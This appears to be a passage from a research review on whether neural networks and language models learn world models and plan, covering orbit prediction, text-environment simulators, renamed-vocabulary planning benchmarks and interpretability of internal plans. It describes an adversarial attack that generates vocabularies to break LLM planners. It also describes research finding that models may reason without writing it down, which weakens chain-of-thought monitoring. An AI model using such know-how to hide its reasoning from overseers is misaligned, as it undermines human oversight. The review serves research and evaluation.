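In *From Kepler to Newton* (February 2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues answered this by making three changes to the training instead of looking for richer data.

The first concerned the coordinates. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, so the network began with no idea that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. It never fully learned this. In small experiments with a one-dimensional wave, Liu and colleagues found that the error in the learned map of space followed

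$$1-R^2 \approx 0.52\, D^{-1.15}\, V^{1.33}$$

where $R^2$ measures how well a linear readout recovers the true position, $D$ is the number of training tokens and $V$ the number of bins. By this formula, ten times as many bins need about 14 times as much data. Coarser bins therefore help, but they also make predictions less precise. The alternative is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and the final experiments did that.

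With ordinary numbers, small errors build up when the network predicts many steps from its own output, and the predicted planet soon falls into the sun or flies away. The second change added random noise to the past positions during training but kept the true next position as the target, so the network learned to recover from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, it predicted better than the best networks that used bins.

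These two changes produced a network that fits ellipses, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did before Newton. A linear probe could recover the size and shape of the orbit from the network's activity almost perfectly ($R^2$ about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). The third change cut the context from 100 past positions to two. With this shorter context, the probe recovered the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9).

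Two positions are enough because of the form of Newton's laws. If $\mathbf r(t)$ is the position and $\mathbf a(t)$ the acceleration that gravity causes, then for a short time step $\Delta t$

$$\mathbf r(t+\Delta t) \approx 2\mathbf r(t) - \mathbf r(t-\Delta t) + \mathbf a(t)\,\Delta t^2$$

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line. The network can copy those from its input, so it only has to compute the pull of gravity. With 100 positions, it can extend the curve instead, which predicts better because a long stretch of orbit averages out the noise. The network with the lower prediction error was therefore not the one that had represented forces.

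Both kinds of network learned from recorded orbits, without intervening in them. Changing only the context length made the network represent forces instead of ellipses, so passive data can't be what had prevented it from doing so. But Liu and colleagues chose a context of two because they already knew Newton's laws, and a scientist facing an unknown law wouldn't have that knowledge. They also used a simpler dataset in which every sun pulls equally hard. In the 2025 data the suns' masses varied, and two positions reveal a planet's speed but not the mass of its sun, so the same context would probably be too short. They didn't repeat the fine-tuning test, so they showed that the network represents force, but not that it would use that representation for a new task.

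A short context is not a general solution either, because an agent may need to remember something it can no longer see, such as the lever in the grid.

### Language models as simulators

To be useful to an agent, a world model has to stay accurate over many actions. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can do this in text environments. The model reads the history and the agent's latest action, then writes the environment's reply. The study has three levels: whether single predictions and long simulated runs are accurate; how accuracy changes with more data, larger models and unfamiliar conditions; and whether the simulator helps an agent.

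The team compared models given three example interactions in context with small models fine-tuned on tens of thousands of recorded interactions, mostly from OpenAI's GPT-4o. For long runs, they let agents act in the simulator and then replayed the same actions in the real environment. The last column of the table shows the success rate after replay divided by the agents' success rate when they acted in the real environment from the start.

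| Environment | Exact predictions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with three examples | Exact predictions, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | Replay success relative to real success, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 77% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 73% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 49% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 57% | 79.1% | 0.67 |
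| StableToolBench (calls to software tools) | 0% | 48.9% | single calls only |

Exact-match scoring is strict because a prediction has to match the real reply word for word. At TextWorld's 70.6% accuracy per step, a run of ten steps would be exact only about 3% of the time if errors were independent. Most plans made in the simulator still worked, so many of the mismatches must have been differences in wording. The near-perfect scores in ALFWorld and SciWorld are less impressive because the simulator received the full starting state there, including things hidden from the agent, such as the contents of closed drawers, so its task was more to track the state than to infer it.

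The simulator's performance improved little beyond about 20,000 trajectories in the three rule-bound environments. It kept improving up to about 70,000 in WebShop and was still improving at 160,000 examples in StableToolBench. A model with 1.5 billion weights was enough for the household and science tasks, but larger models did better in the open-ended environments. The simulator also worked for household layouts and room types absent from training.

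The simulator broke down in two situations. The first was when it had to produce content that the interaction history doesn't determine, such as which products a shop's search returns. In WebShop, plans that GPT-4o made in the simulator succeeded only 56% as often as plans it made in the real shop, but nearly as often when the simulation started from real search results. The second was when the agent behaved unusually. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, completed every TextWorld task in the simulator, but only 69% of those plans worked when replayed in the real environment, even though it completed 97% of the tasks when it worked there directly. The simulator had evidently accepted actions that the real game rejects. *GlobeBench* (2026), a newer benchmark for text simulators, scores this failure separately by testing whether the simulator returns the right error when an action should fail, rather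 than a false success.

More varied records helped. In SciWorld, Li and colleagues replaced 4,000 trajectories from GPT-4o with 1,000 from each of four agents. GPT-4o-mini's relative success after replay rose from 0.49 to 0.81, even though it was not one of the four.

Even an imperfect simulator can be useful before an action that can't be undone. In WebShop, a purchase ends the task, so agents simulated it first and went ahead only if the simulator predicted success. With up to ten such checks, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29% to 35%. GPT-4-turbo's rose from 18% to 33% with two checks, but only to 29% with ten.

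### Passive data, training choices and frontier models

The clearest failures caused by data are those of the shortest-route networks, the championship Othello network and the simulator trained only on GPT-4o's behaviour. In each case the records showed competent behaviour and little of what happens after any other kind. Recorded data can teach a network a lot, as random walks taught one almost every street in Manhattan, but somebody else decides what the data covers. A network that drove its own routes would often still be far from its destination after 60 moves, which is where the random-walk network gets lost, and could train on what happened next. But acting doesn't guarantee an accurate world model. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, found that agents trained on their own interaction can earn high rewards while their world models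 mispredict even a few steps ahead.

The forces were missing largely because of two training choices, how the network received positions and how far back it could look. What a network has to predict also matters. When Beckmann and colleagues examined a small taxi network that also had to predict its own next internal state, they could read where 95% of legal moves led, against 82% in a network of the same size that predicted only turns. Both networks had learned from random walks. This supports Zhu's point about prediction targets.

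Much less is known about frontier models, the most capable ones that companies offer. Vafa and colleagues couldn't fine-tune the proprietary models of 2025, so they gave OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro orbits from five solar systems in context, with ten true forces for each, and didn't mention that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, but the test was small and newer models have long since replaced the ones it used. The newest models in *From Word to World* are GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, also from 2025, and the team prompted them without fine-tuning. These models might have simulated the environments much better after the fine-tuning that raised a model with 7 billion weights to 99.9%.

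Other evidence is mixed. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text world models, reports that frontier models performed near chance at predicting the results of several physical actions in a row, which people do very accurately. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports that even fairly small models keep track of people and things in ordinary stories. Neither result shows whether a current frontier model lacks a coherent map of an environment or has one but loses its place in it. To find out, researchers would need access to the model's internal activity, as Beckmann and colleagues had, and an environment whose true state is known.

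## Planning tests that change the wording but keep the problem

Few researchers can look inside a frontier model, but anyone can test it on the same planning problem in two different wordings. New names should make little difference to a model that plans, but they should lower the scores of one that completes patterns by relying on familiar wording, such as "holding" coming after "pick up". Kambhampati's group built the best-known test of this kind and expects scores to drop sharply.

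### One problem in two vocabularies

Blocksworld has a table, some blocks and one hand. A block is clear if nothing is on top of it and the hand isn't holding it. There are four actions:

- pick up a clear block from the table, if the hand is empty
- unstack a clear block from another block, if the hand is empty
- put the held block down on the table
- stack the held block on a clear block

Suppose that C is on A, that A and B are on the table, and that the goal is to have A on B and B on C. Once C is on the table, B must go onto C before A goes onto B. Putting A on B first would satisfy half of the goal, but A would then have to come off again before B could be moved. The shortest plan has six actions.

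*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) also includes versions of such problems with misleading names or random strings. In the version called Mystery Blocksworld, "clear" becomes "province", "on the table" becomes "planet", "the hand is empty" becomes "harmony", "holding" becomes "pain" and "on top of" becomes "craves". The goal is now that A craves B and B craves C.

| Plan in ordinary words | Plan in Mystery words | What the Mystery action requires |
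|---|---|---|
| Unstack C from A | Feast C from A | C craves A, province C, harmony |
| Put down C | Succumb C | pain C |
| Pick up B | Attack B | province B, planet B, harmony |
| Stack B on C | Overcome B from C | province C, pain B |
| Pick up A | Attack A | province A, planet A, harmony |
| Stack A on B | Overcome A from B | province B, pain A |

A solver could find the second plan without knowing that it is about blocks. For example, attacking B requires harmony, which the feast has just removed, so C has to succumb first. The two versions are the same problem to a conventional planning program.

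### From GPT-4 to o1

*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested the models of the time on the standard set of 600 problems, each with three to five blocks, without a worked example. The results looked very much like pattern completion.

| Model | Ordinary names | Mystery names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 63% | 0.8% |
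| o1-preview | 98% | 53% |

The first three models answered without long written reasoning, and they had problems beyond unfamiliar vocabulary. GPT-4 still solved only 10% of the problems when Valmeekam and colleagues put a full translation of the Mystery words into the prompt. It was also bad at predicting the results of actions, which is necessary for planning. In the original PlanBench experiments, which used ordinary names, GPT-4 correctly described the result of a sequence of actions in 32% of cases.

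*Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) describes an even clearer case of pattern completion. A language model trained on other planning problems solved none of the obfuscated ones, which it had never seen. It tended to ignore the new names and write actions from ordinary Blocksworld, although the prompt did not include those actions.

OpenAI's o1 was different because it was trained to reason at length before answering. It solved 53% of Mystery Blocksworld problems, but that score might partly reflect training on the test, since the Mystery names had been public for two years. When new random strings replaced the names, o1-preview solved 37%. We can't tell how much of that drop came from lost familiarity, because a name like "j4gv801gnu2it0yj" is also harder to keep track of than "overcome".

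The model was still far from reliable. It solved only 24% of 110 larger problems, which had ordinary names but needed at least 20 steps. Valmeekam and colleagues also gave it 100 problems with impossible goals. It recognised 27 as impossible but wrote a full plan for 54 others. In one case it wrote that a missing goal condition should count as met because the condition had been true earlier in the plan.

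### Frontier models against planning programs

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) ran a much harder comparison in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including Blocksworld, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and an elevator that delivers passengers. The Blocksworld tasks had up to 477 blocks. Each model got one attempt per task and no tools, and the program VAL checked whether its plan worked. The planning programs had 30 minutes per task. The study first appeared in November 2025, and a 2026 revision added Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

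| Tasks solved, out of 360 | Ordinary names | Random strings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| LAMA, a widely used planner | 204 | 204 | none |
| Scorpion Maidu, a 2023 competition winner | 234 | 234 | none |

The older models in this table show the large drop Kambhampati expected, but the newest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, does not. With meaningless names, it solved almost as many tasks as a program that won the competition. Some of its remaining drop may be due to chance, since it had only one attempt at each task and solved more tasks with random strings in one domain (34 against 30). It still wrote far more reasoning when the meaningful names were missing, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens.

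The tasks were new, but they came from existing domains, and renaming doesn't hide a domain's structure. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning and found that it often identified Sokoban from the grid and the pushing, even with every name replaced. It also identified Blocksworld and two other domains, and could then have used anything it knew about them. If recognition explained its scores, renaming should have hurt it more in the four domains that it never identified. Instead, it solved seven fewer tasks in each group, falling from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others. That is fairly good evidence against recognition as the main explanation, although a model might also use a resemblance that it never mentions.

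The scores in individual domains suggest that Gemini 3.1 Pro relies on general recipes. It did best where the same few actions repeat, solving all 45 tasks about collecting spanners, while the best planner solved 38. On tasks about coordinating planetary rovers, Gemini solved only 16, while the planner LAMA solved 34. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the goal from the bottom up. This method always works and needs no search, because the model only has to track where the blocks are.

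### When names get in the way

A person who can plan might also do worse with meaningless names. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), most of the 50 participants solved a Blocksworld problem, but the problem used ordinary names, so we can't infer from their results how much worse a competent planner would do with meaningless ones.

*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, late 2026) renamed a growing share of the actions and predicates in the same 40 Blocksworld problems. Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model, solved 67.5% of the problems with no renaming, 47.5% with half the words replaced and 40% with all of them replaced. With only 40 problems, the exact shape of the decline is uncertain, but evidently only part of the model's success depended on the original words.

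In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to invent new vocabularies for planning problems, rewarding it when a DeepSeek model failed to plan with them. One of their tasks was to fetch a key and unlock a door. DeepSeek-R1 solved it 83% of the time with ordinary names, 73% with random English words, and only 14% with the small model's vocabularies. With the same three kinds of names, OpenAI's o4-mini solved it 93%, 57% and 16% of the time.

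DeepSeek-R1 was then asked to work out what the words meant in a simpler task, walking to a given object. It recovered most of the meanings, even for vocabularies it had failed to plan with. When the problems were rewritten using its own translations, it planned well again. It could therefore decode the words and plan separately, but it often failed to do both at once. It also corrected itself less with the vocabularies it failed on, where its reasoning contained about four expressions of self-correction, such as "wait", compared with 34 for the others.

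This makes a fall in scores harder to interpret. Misleading names would defeat a pure pattern completer, but they might also defeat a model that can plan but reads badly, just as people are slow to name the colour of the ink when the word "red" is printed in blue. GPT-4's failure when given a translation was more informative, though it also had to translate its answer back. The attack does show that DeepSeek-R1 did not plan from the stated rules alone. Obadinma and Zhu tested only models from 2025, so it is unknown whether newer models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro are as vulnerable.

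One method had DeepSeek-R1 restate the key-and-door task as an optimisation problem and write code to solve it. Changing the names in the task cut its success from 98% to 3%, presumably because a solver can't help if the model misstates the problem. Acting one step at a time and seeing each result gave 53% success with the same changed names. An agent that can observe what its actions do depends less on understanding the description.

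### Long puzzles and "The Illusion of Thinking"

Researchers can also make a puzzle bigger instead of changing its wording. A general method should keep working past the size at which remembered solutions would run out. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a much-discussed paper from Apple, tests this on four puzzles with models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini.

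The best-known result is on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a stack of disks must be moved to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a disk on a smaller one. Solving it with $n$ disks takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves. Accuracy collapsed at around eight disks, which require at least 255 moves. Near that point, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left.

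Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the models were reaching their output limits or cutting their answers short to avoid them. One model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. But by Lawsen's own estimate of ten tokens per move, an eight-disk puzzle needs only about 2,550 tokens, and the models could write 64,000. Shojaee and colleagues add that the first wrong move in an eight-disk puzzle typically came at around move 40, while a full solution takes at least 255 moves.

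Small errors also compound. If a model had a 99.7% chance of getting each move right, independently of the others, it would solve 91% of puzzles with five disks, 46% with eight and 5% with ten. Accuracy can therefore fall steeply even if a model understands the puzzle. But compounding doesn't fully explain the results. At that error rate, only about 11% of attempts at eight disks would go wrong within the first 40 moves, and the models did much worse, so their error rate per move must have risen as the puzzle grew.

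In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) avoided long answers on the Tower of Hanoi by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still began to fail at about eight disks. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers nine puzzles and newer models such as GPT-5 Pro, also attributes collapse on the Tower of Hanoi to errors that build up as the model loses track of the puzzle's state.

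These failures are in executing a plan rather than finding one. Shojaee and colleagues put the solution algorithm in the prompt, and the models still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. The paper treats this result as especially worrying, and it is for an agent that has to follow long instructions. But because the models failed even when given the method, their scores on large towers are weak evidence of how well they plan. *LEAD* (2026) separates execution from planning by always supplying the best strategy, and compares writing a long sequence of moves at once with making each move from a fresh prompt that contains only the current state.

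Models can also write a program instead of listing every move. Lawsen asked several of them for a function that prints the solution to the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, which has 32,767 moves. They wrote correct functions in under 5,000 tokens, although he ran too few trials to give precise success rates. The collapse therefore matters little to an agent that can run code. But the result is weak evidence of planning, because the puzzle is a standard exercise in programming textbooks. Shojaee and colleagues make the same objection, and accept that code would be informative for a problem with no known algorithm.

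### Crossings that need search

The more useful part of the dispute concerned River Crossing. In this puzzle, several actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Lawsen pointed out that the puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three people, so the Apple team (Shojaee and colleagues) had marked models wrong on impossible problems. The team has since limited its analysis to fewer than six pairs, but replies that the models mostly failed even with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 crossings. One of those models, a Claude model, was nearly perfect on a Tower of Hanoi puzzle that takes 31 moves. The team suggests that larger River Crossing puzzles are rarer on the web, which would probably matter if models rely on familiar examples.

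When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four. It had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, even though those solutions are far shorter. This is probably because a boat for four allows a simple procedure in which two pairs cross, one pair rows back, and nobody is ever separated from their partner. Repeating this takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs. In a boat for three, a pair that crosses has to come back unless a pair splits up, and most ways of splitting up break the rules, so the solver has to look ahead.

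This is better evidence about planning than the Tower of Hanoi, because the model failed on short problems that need search and succeeded on long ones that don't. It comes from a single 2025 model with ten attempts per puzzle, so the test would be worth repeating on current models.

### Search in written reasoning

A reasoning model may find its answer by searching in writing. If the written predictions determine which action the model chooses, this search meets all three requirements that Bush and colleagues set for planning. Some people would say that the planning happened in the text and the network only completed patterns in it. But the written reasoning is part of the agent, so the agent has planned, just as a person who solves a puzzle on paper has solved it. Because the search may depend on the text, a correct answer doesn't show that the network can plan without writing. Testing that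 requires evidence from inside the network.

A more serious difficulty is that renaming leaves the structure of a problem intact, so a model with a very large stock of structural patterns could pass every test of this kind. Ruling this out would require small problems with newly invented rules, stated in plain words. The plans should be short, so that models don't fail because of length alone, and no simple recipe should work. Some problems should have no solution, since a model that merely produces likely plans will produce a plan anyway, as o1 usually did. If a model plans, its success should depend mainly on how many alternatives it has to examine, whereas the success of a model that draws on stored patterns should depend mainly on how closely the new rules resemble familiar ones, even when the amount of search is the same.

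Asking for the shortest plan would also help, because putting every block on the table first gives a valid plan for any Blocksworld problem, but often a longer one than necessary. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) therefore examines whether frontier models find optimal plans, not just valid ones. Corrêa and colleagues did not test for optimal plans, but they expect conventional planners to keep a decisive advantage in finding them.

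Memorizing complete plans does not adequately explain how the best models solve these problems. Three blocks can form only 13 arrangements, which gives 156 problems with different starts and goals, few enough to store every answer in a table. Ten blocks can form about 59 million arrangements, which gives more than $10^{15}$ such problems. A model that solves problems of that size must be using something more general. This may be a recipe for one domain, or a method such as "try a move, check the result, go back if it fails", which a network can also learn from human text. There is no obvious point where patterns end and planning begins, so for an agent as a whole the distinction is largely one of degree. Agents differ in how many of their choices depend on predicted consequences, how far ahead they predict, and how unfamiliar the rules can be before they stop predicting.

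The distinction is sharper for a single choice, as in the grid with the key and the lever. If the prompt states a new rule that makes the usual action useless and the agent takes that action anyway, it didn't use the rule to predict what would happen.

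## Signs of planning inside neural networks

To find out whether a network can plan without writing, researchers look for plans in its internal activity. A convincing case meets four requirements:

1. Researchers can read a future action or outcome from the activity before it happens.
2. When they alter that activity, the behaviour changes as the altered plan predicts.
3. The network weighs alternatives, for example by giving up a route that turns out to be blocked.
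4. Extra computing time before acting produces a better plan.

Being able to predict a model's later outputs from its activations is weak evidence of planning by itself. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its later outputs, but counting in twos takes no planning. A network that gains nothing from extra time to compute may still be planning, because it may already find the best plan in the time it has.

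### Arrows on a Sokoban board

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) trained a network to play it by reinforcement learning, with no separate world model or search procedure. The network beat the best earlier systems and performed better when given extra computation time. This behavior looked like planning, but nobody had checked what happened inside the network.

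Bush and colleagues trained and examined a network of the same design, using a board with 8 × 8 squares and four boxes. The network's memory has three layers, each laid out like the board with 32 numbers per square, and the network updates this memory three times before every move. For each square, the researchers used a simple probe to predict, from only the square's 32 numbers in one layer, the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, if ever, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes that read the board directly, so the network itself had computed most of the answer. When drawn as arrows, the predictions form routes that connect boxes to targets, though often with an arrow missing.

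As the network computes, the routes extend forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In some levels, the network first forms an obvious route, then replaces it with a longer one when the first turns out to be blocked. In others, it reassigns a box to a different target. These examples suggest that the network compares alternatives, but because they were selected, they don't show how reliably it does so.

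The evidence on thinking time is broader. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra memory updates. The arrows came to match its later moves more closely. The agent also solved more levels with the extra time, which suggests that it wasn't merely settling on a choice, good or bad. Among versions of the network saved during early training, those with more readable arrows tended to benefit more from it.

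To test whether the arrows guide the agent, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route to the same destination. The agent normally takes the short route. At every step, they added the pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and they also added an arrow towards the long route until the agent had followed it. When they did this in the last layer, the agent walked the long route in 99% of cases and pushed a box along it in 81%. With random patterns of similar strength, the rates were 28% and 4%. Disturbing the short route therefore sometimes sends the agent around it, but far too rarely to explain the result.

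This network learned to represent where the boxes would go, even though its training never required it to predict what a push would do. The experiments of Richens and colleagues lack this kind of evidence. The arrows are a partial world model, because they represent only the results of moves the agent intends to make. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a different type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

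*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) describes another network of this design. The benefit of eight extra thinking steps appeared within the first 70 million steps of training. This benefit then grew on hard levels but shrank on medium ones, presumably because the network had learned to solve those without the extra time.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied only the network that proposes moves in the chess program Leela Chess Zero. The full program searches through possible continuations, but the network answers in a single pass. They picked tactical puzzles with one best line of play that is hard to find without thinking ahead.

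The main test replaced the network's activity at one square with activity from a different chess position. This had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of current move if a future move in the best line would land on that square. Cutting a single connection that carried information from such a square also made the network much less likely to choose the correct move. A network that judged only the current position would have little reason to depend on those squares.

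Jenner and colleagues followed one line of play and did not test whether the network compares several. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that the network considers more than one sequence of moves and processes information up to seven moves ahead, though this varied greatly with the position.

A network can look ahead and still not act on what it finds. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests on puzzles where the network appears to find the solution and then lose it before answering. It concludes that learned priors, in effect habits about which moves are usually good, override the look-ahead. Researchers can therefore read a plan inside a network that doesn't follow it.

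Leela's networks learn from games the program plays against itself, imitating the better moves that the program's search finds. Their look-ahead may therefore be a compressed copy of an explicit search, whereas the Sokoban network had no search to copy.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, to complete a couplet about someone who sees a carrot and has to grab it. The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The team had expected it to write the line without planning ahead and find a rhyme when it reached the end.

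To look inside Claude, researchers trained a more readable network to imitate parts of it. This network has 30 million *features*, many of which become active for something a person can recognise, such as a particular word. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features also made the word "like" more probable, which set up the comparison to a rabbit.

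The team then intervened in Claude itself. When they suppressed "rabbit", the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they added a feature for "green", taken from another poem, Claude tended to end the line with "green", but only if they added it at the line break. When they added "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, Claude ended the line with that word in 70% of cases.

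So Claude had a target that researchers could read, and changing it changed the line. The evidence that Claude weighed alternatives is weaker. Two candidate words were active together, and suppressing one led Claude to use the other, but nothing shows that Claude compared the lines that each would lead to. Lindsey and colleagues didn't test the effect of extra computing time.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" found features for planned words in only about half the poems it examined, either because its tools missed some or because Claude doesn't always plan. The paper also reports that its method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried, and that the published cases are the successes. The experiment shows that a language model can plan a rhyme, but not how often models plan anything.

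### How common such planning is

Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion weights. The model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which rhymes just as well, but its features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word, so it had not planned the rhyme in advance.

They then examined 60 programming tasks that the model could solve. It planned in 13 and improvised in 11, and the method was inconclusive for the other 36. One of the planned tasks was to sort a list of pairs by their second element. The model wrote a comma in its sorting command because it was going to refer to element 1 (programmers count from zero). When they suppressed the features for that "1", the model closed the bracket instead and the program failed its test.

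The same model before instruction tuning (further training on following requests) solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the team had selected tasks that the tuned model solved. Pretraining had taught the model to form plans, but it was bad at choosing between them. In one failure, the untuned model was preparing two different formulas and followed the wrong one. When the team suppressed that formula, the model wrote the correct one.

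Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights and reached a much stronger conclusion, that such planning is universal. They measured how a network's activity differs between first lines with different rhymes, then added that difference to its activity at the end of a new first line. The second line usually took the new rhyme, and the words before it changed too. One ending changed from "where true joy will sing" to "bathed in a golden light". They also removed the first line and last word from couplets the models had written, then asked for the last word again. Every model produced the intended rhyme more often than expected by chance.

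In most of the models, however, the change had a strong effect only when made at the last word of the first line. Altering the activity there may simply make the network behave as if the line ended in a different word. It would then rhyme with that word whether or not it had chosen an ending for the next line in advance.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested whether models store a plan for the rhyme after the first line's rhyme word. In the largest models of three families, a probe could read the coming rhyme at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced the activity there with activity from a couplet with another rhyme. Only Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme, in 63% of completions at the best layer, though this figure comes from just five pairs of prompts. Five attention heads, components that copy information from one position in the text to another, accounted for most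 of the effect. The other models, with up to 70 billion weights, hardly changed their rhymes. They took the rhyme directly from the rhyme word when producing the next one and did not use the information at the line break.

Maar and colleagues had also found that changes at the line break worked well only in Gemma-3-27B and Gemma-2-9B. The two studies have mostly consistent findings about what the networks do, but differ on how much of it counts as planning.

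Hanna and Ameisen set a stricter standard for planning, under which a planned word must also make the model write words that lead up to it. In their simplest task, a model has to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", because the next word will be "accountant". Alibaba's Qwen-3 with 14 billion weights chose "an" correctly over 80% of the time, while the smallest versions always wrote "a". When the researchers suppressed the features for the coming word, models that had succeeded made more mistakes, so the choice of "an" depended on "accountant".

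Couplets were harder for the models. In the larger Qwen models, changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words leading up to it suited the new rhyme no better than the original words did. The models generally began the second line without a target rhyme and retrieved the rhyme near the line's end. This test left the first line available to the models, which may hide a weak effect that Maar and colleagues could detect by removing that line. A few features did prepare short phrases, such as "in the night".

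In these open models, planning usually covers a word or a short phrase, and larger models plan more. They seem to plan even less when writing ordinary prose. When Ma and Rui tried to predict the eighth token ahead in general text, their probe did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

### Reasoning that stays unwritten

The largest model in these studies has 70 billion weights, and companies' best models are more capable. A sign that those models may do more internally comes from OpenAI. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied how well models reason without writing their reasoning down. This ability improves as the pretrained model's perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text of $N$ tokens:

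$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_0,\ldots,x_{i-1})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Some changes to the network's architecture also improve unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training data written by models can make a model better at controlling what its written reasoning shows. The OpenAI team expects both trends to make future models harder to monitor.

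If so, written reasoning will show less and less of how a model reached its choice, and anyone who looks for plans only in the text will miss some. But a model that has learned more facts and recipes would also solve more problems without writing, even if it didn't plan by comparing alternatives. The OpenAI result is a good reason to look for internal plans in the newest models, but it doesn't show that such plans exist.

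Looped transformers, which send their activity through the same layers several times, could make signs of planning easier to test. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer. The Sokoban network works similarly, updating its memory three times per move. In a looped model where the number of passes can vary, researchers could check whether more passes produce a better plan.

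### Learning to plan from play and from text

The networks that learned by playing meet more of the requirements than the language models do.

| Network | Main source of learning | Future readable | Altering it changes behaviour | Weighs alternatives | Extra time helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban agent | Its own play | Yes | Yes, in 99% (walking) and 81% (pushing) | Probably; it redraws blocked routes | Yes |
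| Leela chess network | Self-play guided by search | Yes | Yes on many puzzles, but habit can win | Some evidence | Not testable in one pass |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Text, then further training | In about half the poems | Yes, in 70% | Two candidates, no comparison seen | Not tested |
| Gemma-3-27B | Text, then further training | Yes | Yes, in 63% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Qwen-3 14B | Text, then further training | Yes | New rhyme, but the line doesn't lead up to it | Not tested | Not tested |

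One reason, Hanna and Ameisen suggest, is that a model never has to continue from its own mistakes during pretraining. Even if it would have written "a" before "accountant", the data gives it the correct "an" before it predicts the next word. An agent that pushes a box into the wrong corner has to continue from there, so training on its own actions may put more pressure on it to plan. They didn't test this hypothesis, and it can't be the full explanation, because Nainani and colleagues found plans in a model that had only been pretrained.

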